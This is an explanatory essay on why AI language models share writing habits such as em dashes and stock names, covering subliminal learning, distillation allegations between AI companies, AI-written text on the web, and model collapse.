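In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that refers to owls.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers.
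5. Ask the copy for its favourite animal, and compare it with a copy trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

A student model trained on the output of a teacher model that prefers owls sometimes comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also with Qwen2.5 7B, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They didn't find it when the teacher and student had started from different random weights. Their theoretical explanation was that training on a teacher's output pulls a student towards the teacher when both began from the same weights.

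The follow-ups from 2026 mostly agree that a shared starting point matters a lot. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats, dogs or tigers would pass between Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found no transfer in either direction. Qwen named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers generated by an Olmo model that preferred cats, and 1.2% after.

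Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found some transfer between unrelated models by running thousands of small student models with varied settings. They counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, then measured how far the preference had risen in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
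|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These are small models with a deliberately planted preference, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues found that the preference also transferred when they trained all the weights, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

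To find out what carried the teacher's preference for an animal, the researchers also took the untuned model's number sequences and replaced each number with one drawn at random at the biased teacher's frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5–36% in OLMo. Slight shifts in how often the teacher used each number were therefore enough to carry much of the preference in Pythia.

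For verbal tics, this matters mainly when a developer trains on its own models' output, because teacher and student may then share a starting point. In that case, deleting every answer that contains "goblin" might not fully remove the preference. Ordinary copying is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's case, though, because the company found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. When a developer trains on another company's output, the starting models differ, so a tic probably spreads almost entirely through the visible words in the answers.

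On-policy distillation, a newer technique, deserves more caution. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. The technique requires the teacher's full probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and for open ones but can't get from a rival's paid service.

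### Reading descent from style

If student models resemble their teachers, similarities between models may be clues to their ancestry. Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench writing leaderboard, compiles the words and phrases each model overuses in creative writing into a "slop profile". He then uses a bioinformatics program to infer lineage trees from the similarity of the profiles (dbreunig, 2025, *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry*). In May 2025, the updated version of DeepSeek's R1 resembled Google's Gemini models, and Paech concluded that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini to generate its training data. iAfrica reports that the developer of another tool, SpeechMap, also thought R1's reasoning traces looked like Gemini's.

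The change between versions is the most persuasive evidence. DeepSeek's raters and web data presumably changed less in a few months than its model's phrasing did, so a new source of examples is a reasonable guess. The tree adds little, because the program would arrange any set of profiles into a tree, even those of models with no common ancestor, and a model that learned from four others can't be drawn on a single branch.

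Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from five models, showed it answers from a sixth, and recorded which of the five it chose. It attributed 82.8% of Grok 2's answers to ChatGPT. That could mean that xAI trained Grok 2 on ChatGPT's output, but the classifier had to choose one of the five even if none was a good match. When ChatGPT was the sixth model, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a substantial amount of synthetic text. The ChatGPT model in the test, GPT-4o, can't have learned from Phi-4, because it came out months earlier. The classifier can detect that two models write similarly, but not which one, if either, learned from the other.

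Two models can also resemble each other for reasons other than copying:

- Both may have learned from the same public set. The two models tuned on UltraChat were hard to tell apart, although neither had learned from the other.
- Their raters or judges may have had similar tastes, which training then amplified.
- Both may have learned the same human clichés. In Jiang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o wrote nearly identical advertisements for an iPhone case, with phrases such as "elevate your iPhone with our", according to sharmaashish, in *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*. Such phrases fill real advertisements as well.
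- One may have been continuing the other's conversation. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a model that took over a conversation from another drifted so far towards its style that a classifier's odds of naming the first model rose by a factor of about 680, without any training. When the researchers rewrote the earlier turns in a third model's style, the replies shifted towards that model.

A model's claims about its identity are no better as proof that it was trained on another model's output. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses trick prompts to measure how often a model claims to be another model, such as Claude or GPT. DeepSeek V3 attracted attention in December 2024 by calling itself ChatGPT. But people have posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that a model could learn to say this from ordinary web pages.

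Copying can also go unnoticed, because a developer can filter out the obvious markers. A planted watermark would be much better evidence, since it rarely appears by chance, but it would not show whether the student's developer had collected the marked text on purpose.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and said publicly that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" OpenAI's models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the memo's description of the methods, which include "third-party routers" that hide where requests come from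 and pipelines that combine generated data with preference training.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic considers distillation itself legitimate but objects to breaches of its terms and regional restrictions. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort, begun in July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It connected more than 15,000 users to the activity and said people linked to Moonshot were behind a core group.

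The companies have published totals and descriptions of methods. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no independently published server logs, account records or training data establish that the latest campaigns took place. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned heavily from GPT-6 Astra.

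More independent evidence comes from Reuters, which reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. Its investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that Chinese firms and universities used OpenAI's models and other American tools to build training data for Qwen and other systems. This shows that the practice is common in China, but it provides less evidence about the flagship models whose style people compare.

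Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). When American officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July, researchers replied that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless in September. It argues that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to an article in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

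Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Style could therefore also pass from Chinese models to American ones.

All the parties have commercial or political reasons for what they say, and Anthropic also uses its allegations to argue for export controls on chips. If its totals are right and the three developers collected equal shares of the 16 million exchanges, each developer's exchanges would need to average only about 30 tokens to match Gudibande and colleagues' largest training set. That set was enough to copy ChatGPT's tone and layout almost completely. The effect on a commercial model's essays and stories could be smaller, because its developer would mix these answers with much other data, and OpenAI's account suggests that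 the collectors mostly wanted reasoning.

### Does copying explain the shared habits?

Copying another model can't explain where a habit began. ChatGPT-3.5 already overused "delve" when there was no major rival chatbot to copy. It could have learned the word from an earlier OpenAI model, but then that model's habit would need an explanation.

The planted habits imply that a model trained on the output of another company's model should pick up its arbitrary preferences along with the useful ones. Gemini, GPT and Claude all write stories about lighthouses, but the names they favour differ sharply. If Google had trained on large numbers of GPT's stories, Gemini should also favour the name "Mara". Similarly, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both overuse antithesis but prefer different wordings.

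So copying probably isn't the main reason the largest American companies' models share these habits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company might copy only mathematics and code, and later training could replace the names its model picked up with new favourites. A company might also mix output from several models, which would dilute the quirks of each and leave the habits they share.

Olmo 3 is a better candidate for copying. Many of its post-training stories come from WildChat and were written by OpenAI's models, so copying could well have introduced "Elara", the name it uses most. But Olmo uses the name far more often than it appears in those stories, while the student models in *Asking Back* ended up close to their teacher's rate. Something after the copying must have increased Olmo's use of the name.

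The Chinese models are harder to assess. In Freeburg's counts, DeepSeek V3 used em dashes more often than GPT-4o and about as often as Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developer might have trained it on Claude's output, or on GPT-4o's output and amplified the habit, or on neither. In the Mandarin study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used "not X, but Y" nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, so training on OpenAI's output would be at most part of the cause.

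The reports about Astra allow a sharper test because Astra has recognisable quirks. It uses "need not" far more often than its predecessor did, and it uses hardly any em dashes. If the DeepSeek model upgraded on 17 October learned from Astra, it should use "need not" more often and em dashes less often than it did before the upgrade. Raters' tastes could explain the drop in em dashes, but they would be unlikely to increase the use of "need not" at the same time.

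## AI-written text on the web as a source of the habits

A developer can also train on other models' writing without meaning to, because the web pages it collects now include many written with chatbots. This can explain a habit only if enough AI-written text was online before the developer collected its data.

### How much of the web is AI-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analyzed about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that many developers train on. The study used Open Pangram, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote or substantially edited a text. The program flagged 10% of a random sample from July 2026. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after its launch, the share was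 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026).

The claim that over a third of new websites are AI-written comes from an earlier study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026). They sampled English pages from the Internet Archive for each of 33 months, from August 2022 to May 2025. The sample was roughly 10,000 addresses a month, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. A detector classified the longest paragraph of each page. By mid-2025 it labelled about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, so the figure includes pages that people wrote with a model's help.

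The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI, so the researchers corrected their totals using error rates estimated from texts of known origin and from pages captured before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text.

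| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, any age | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, any age | August 2026 | 33% |

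The 10% and 33% figures both describe English pages of any age in the same archive, a month apart. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and corrected for AI text that detectors miss, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that one detector flagged. It isn't clear that these differences explain a threefold gap, so the true share for English pages is uncertain.

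AI text is also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 11.6% of pages from the most widely linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least linked ones. Their estimates are about 6% for .edu and .gov pages and 29.5% for .com pages. A developer that favours well-linked or institutional sites would therefore collect much less AI text than one that uses the whole crawl.

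### What blending can do to a habit

Suppose AI-written text makes up a share *s* of the words in the training data and uses a phrase *m* times as often as people do. The mixture then uses the phrase at

$$(1-s) + s \cdot m$$

times the human rate. If *s* is 0.35 and *m* is 12, which is GPT-6 Astra's multiple for corrective framing, the result is 4.85. A base model that reproduced this mixture exactly would use the phrase almost five times as often as people do, so contamination can pass on a habit. But the result is an average of the human rate and the AI rate, so it can never exceed the AI rate. To reach Astra's multiple of 12 by blending alone at the same share, the AI text would have to use the phrase about 32 times as often as people.

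The table gives the mixture's rate, as a multiple of the human rate, for three habits and three shares of AI text.

| Habit in the AI text | 10% AI text | 24% AI text | 35% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective framing, at Astra's 12 times the human rate | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Em dashes, at GPT-5's 2.5 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Em dashes, at Astra's 0.12 times | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a developer that trains on a whole crawl, since most crawled pages are not new. The bottom row also implies that the web's em-dash rate will fall if people publish a lot of Astra's text.

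Bestvater and colleagues counted some of these habits on pages published after November 2022. The rates are per 10,000 words, averaged over six months.

| Six months from | Em dashes | AI-typical vocabulary | "It's not just X, it's Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| July 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| January 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| July 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
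| January 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| July 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| January 2026 | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

The Pew study reports that use of the vocabulary (27 entries such as "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry") more than doubled and that use of the antithesis nearly tripled. Both increases depend heavily on the first row, which is probably based on few pages, because little of what was online in early 2023 dated from after November 2022. Measured from the second half of 2023, the vocabulary rose by about 21% and the antithesis by about 26%. The rise in em dashes is better supported, since the latest rate is at least 1.9 times that in any of the first four rows.

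Even after that rise, the recent pages contain only about 1.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with GPT-4.1's 10.62 in Freeburg's essays. If 35% of the pages are AI-written and human writers use dashes as often as before, the AI-written pages must average a little over two per 1,000 words. A base model trained only on these pages would use about a tenth as many dashes as GPT-4.1. Essays contain more dashes than the average web page, which may explain part of that gap but probably not all of it.

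### Which came first

If AI-written text on the web caused a habit, the habit should have become common there before models picked it up. But models picked up "delve" and the em dash before either became common on the web.

ChatGPT-3.5 overused "delve" in 2024, though its training text can have held very little AI writing, because almost no new websites were AI-written before ChatGPT launched. The word then spread through published research, where its frequency rose by more than 1,500% across major scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, according to a finding by Kousha and Thelwall cited in *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Kobak and colleagues found that words that models overuse, not only "delve", became over-represented in biomedical publications.

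The em dash became more common later. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined 69,632 preprints on medRxiv, a server for medical papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. He registered his analysis plan before computing any results. The share of papers with at least one em dash in the Discussion, the section where authors interpret their findings, was 4.23% before ChatGPT's release and 11.58% after it. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, the first full year after the release, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025.

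Czuma's controls make a general change in fashion or software an unlikely cause:

- He split the papers from before ChatGPT at an arbitrary date, June 2021, and found almost no difference between the halves (0.13 percentage points).
- Em dashes hardly increased in the acknowledgments and data-availability statements, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. A change in the server's file conversion would have affected those sections too.
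- Eight of Kobak and colleagues' marker words also became more common in the abstracts, with an odds ratio of 4.05.

The study can't tell which papers a model helped to write.

In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma applied a similar design to 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. He counted only em dashes without spaces, because American press style puts spaces around the mark. Their rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 0.217 in 2025. Hyphens did not become rarer, so software that turns hyphens into dashes can't explain the rise. The 224 offices that issued releases in every year showed nearly the same increase as the whole set, so new members can't fully explain it either. Czuma calls the result exploratory because one of his checks failed. His program was supposed to remove the dash in each release's dateline ("CITY,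 ST —"), but a dash remained near the start of about 5% of releases, above his limit of 2%. Staff turnover after the 2024 election may also have contributed to the rise.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, already used 4.12 em dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's test, when recent web pages contained about 0.5. The web's rate began to rise only in 2025. It has since doubled, while the rate in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra has fallen to almost zero. If models got the habit from the web, their rate should have risen over that period too.

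The dates fit contamination better for antithesis. OpenAI's models began using "rather than" heavily in research papers after GPT-4o, when the web already held plenty of AI text. But much of that text presumably came from GPT-4o and similar models, and GPT-4o used "rather than" about as rarely as people did in 2019 papers, so it could not have passed on the habit. The form "it's not just X, it's Y" was spreading at the same time. Barron's counted it in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025 (Liebergall 2026, *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*). Two of the companies said that their communications staff use AI, while Schwab said that a person had written the line Barron's found in its text.

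Stock names also reached the web late. Almost all the fake papers with authors such as Elena Vasquez date from 2026, and "Elara" was rare in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

### Base models trained on newer text

A direct test would compare base models whose training text ends at different dates. If AI-written text on the web contributes to the habits, they should be stronger in models with later dates. No published study appears to have done this, and the indirect evidence gives little sign of such a trend.

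- The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, inside the 0.42 to 0.58 that Bestvater and colleagues found on web pages from 2023 and 2024. The model's figure rests on four dashes, but it suggests that the base model simply matched the web.
- In the Mandarin study, ten of the twelve open models, base and tuned, used "not X, but Y" less than about half as often as people did.
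- AI-written pages are more cheerful than human ones. Dolezal and colleagues scored their positive sentiment at 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. If this had shaped Olmo 3's base model, its stories should have been gentler than human ones. Instead they contained more than twice as much conflict.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Llama 3.1's base model imitated human texts better than the much older davinci-002. The paper also found that models from the same company usually don't resemble each other in style, even when they share training data or a base model. This suggests that web text influences a finished model's style less than what the developer does later.

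These models may also be too old to settle the question. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of crawled pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The newest models have therefore learned the most from such pages, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their base models. An open developer such as the Allen Institute could test this by training two small base models on the same mixture of sources, one using text collected before November 2022 and the other using text collected in 2026, and counting the habits in both.

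### Model collapse and style

Researchers have studied contamination mostly as a threat to quality. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues warned of model collapse, in which models degrade as developers train each generation on the previous one's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains that the early work assumed a "replace" scenario, in which a developer discards its old data and trains only on the last model's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that developers don't work this way, and that collapse is avoidable in an "accumulate" scenario, where developers add new data to the old.

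The two assumptions have different consequences for a tic. Suppose a model uses a phrase at 12 times the human rate, and each new model copies its training data exactly. Under replacement, every later model uses it at 12 times the human rate, because there is no human text to dilute it. Under accumulation with a 35% share of AI text, the next model uses it at 4.85 times the human rate. Adding that model's own output to the data doesn't change the average, so later models use it at that rate too. If people also keep adding text that uses the phrase at the old human rate, the models' rate falls.

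Post-training changes this calculation. Suppose that it multiplies the base model's rate by a factor *a*, and that each generation trains on a fresh mixture with a share *s* of text from the previous model. Over many generations the rate approaches

$$\frac{a(1-s)}{1-as}$$

times the human rate, as long as *as* is below 1. With no AI text in the mixture, a factor of 2.5 produces a model at 2.5 times the human rate. With *s* at 0.35, the rate reaches about 6 times the human rate three generations later and eventually approaches 13. A modest preference among raters or judges could therefore grow into a strong habit with help from the web, although neither would produce it alone. This is only a calculation. Nobody has measured *a* over successive generations, and developers break the loop when they act on users' complaints, as they seem to have done with the dash.

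Several companies' models write the web's AI text, which should favour shared habits over peculiar ones. If four companies' models each write a quarter of the AI text, and one uses a phrase at 12 times the human rate while the others use it at the human rate, the phrase appears at about twice the human rate in a mixture with 35% AI text. If all four use it at 12 times the human rate, it appears at 4.85 times the human rate. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* finds that developers' web collections overlap substantially, so their models would all learn much the same mixture. Dolezal and colleagues consider it an open question whether collapse occurs at all when many different models contribute.

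They also found less effect on style than people expect. The pages in their monthly samples did not become significantly more alike in style as AI text increased (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.17), although 83% of the American adults they surveyed agreed that distinct individual writing styles are disappearing from the internet. With 33 months of data, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They did find that AI-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were.

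Dolezal and colleagues expect contamination to affect pretraining more than post-training, since developers mostly use newly generated data for post-training. If so, contamination will have little influence on habits that post-training creates. But the new data often consists of another model's answers, which can pass on that model's tics directly.

### What human writers do in response

The human text in the mixture is changing too. Mezeklieva describes research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that the words ChatGPT favours have become more common in unscripted conversations and academic talks, by roughly 25% to 50% a year. Since people don't paste chatbot text into unscripted conversations, they must have picked up some of these words themselves. Journalists may be adopting such words too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports uptake in news writing, though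 journalists may also have used a model to write.

Other writers avoid the words. Mezeklieva cites Geng and Trotta's finding that "delve" declined after people began to associate it with ChatGPT, while "significant", which drew less attention, kept rising. Bestvater has heard people say they now avoid em dashes, and he suggests that such avoidance could show up in Pew's chart, according to Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026). In the chart's last six months, vocabulary and antithesis both fell slightly, but em dashes rose by 30%. The fall in vocabulary could just as easily have come from newer models using well-known tics less often.

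Mezeklieva tested deliberate avoidance by having participants edit a news article to make it read as more clearly human, then passing each edited version to the next person in a chain. Participants were told they were competing with a simulated model that had already learned the previous participants' tricks. By the participants' own judgment, no chain ran out of ideas. But the vocabulary became steadily less varied, while sentence complexity showed no systematic change. People trying to sound human seem to drop conspicuous words without replacing them with unusual ones.

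Both reactions affect how researchers should measure tics. When people adopt a phrase, the gap between a model's rate and the human rate shrinks even if the model hasn't changed, as with "rather than" in research papers from 2026. Adoption also makes the phrase more common in the human-written part of the next web crawl, and an AI-authorship detector would not count that as contamination. When people avoid a phrase, the next base model should use it less. Raters may also change their preferences, and the people in Juzek and Ward's second experiment already tended to choose against "nuanced".
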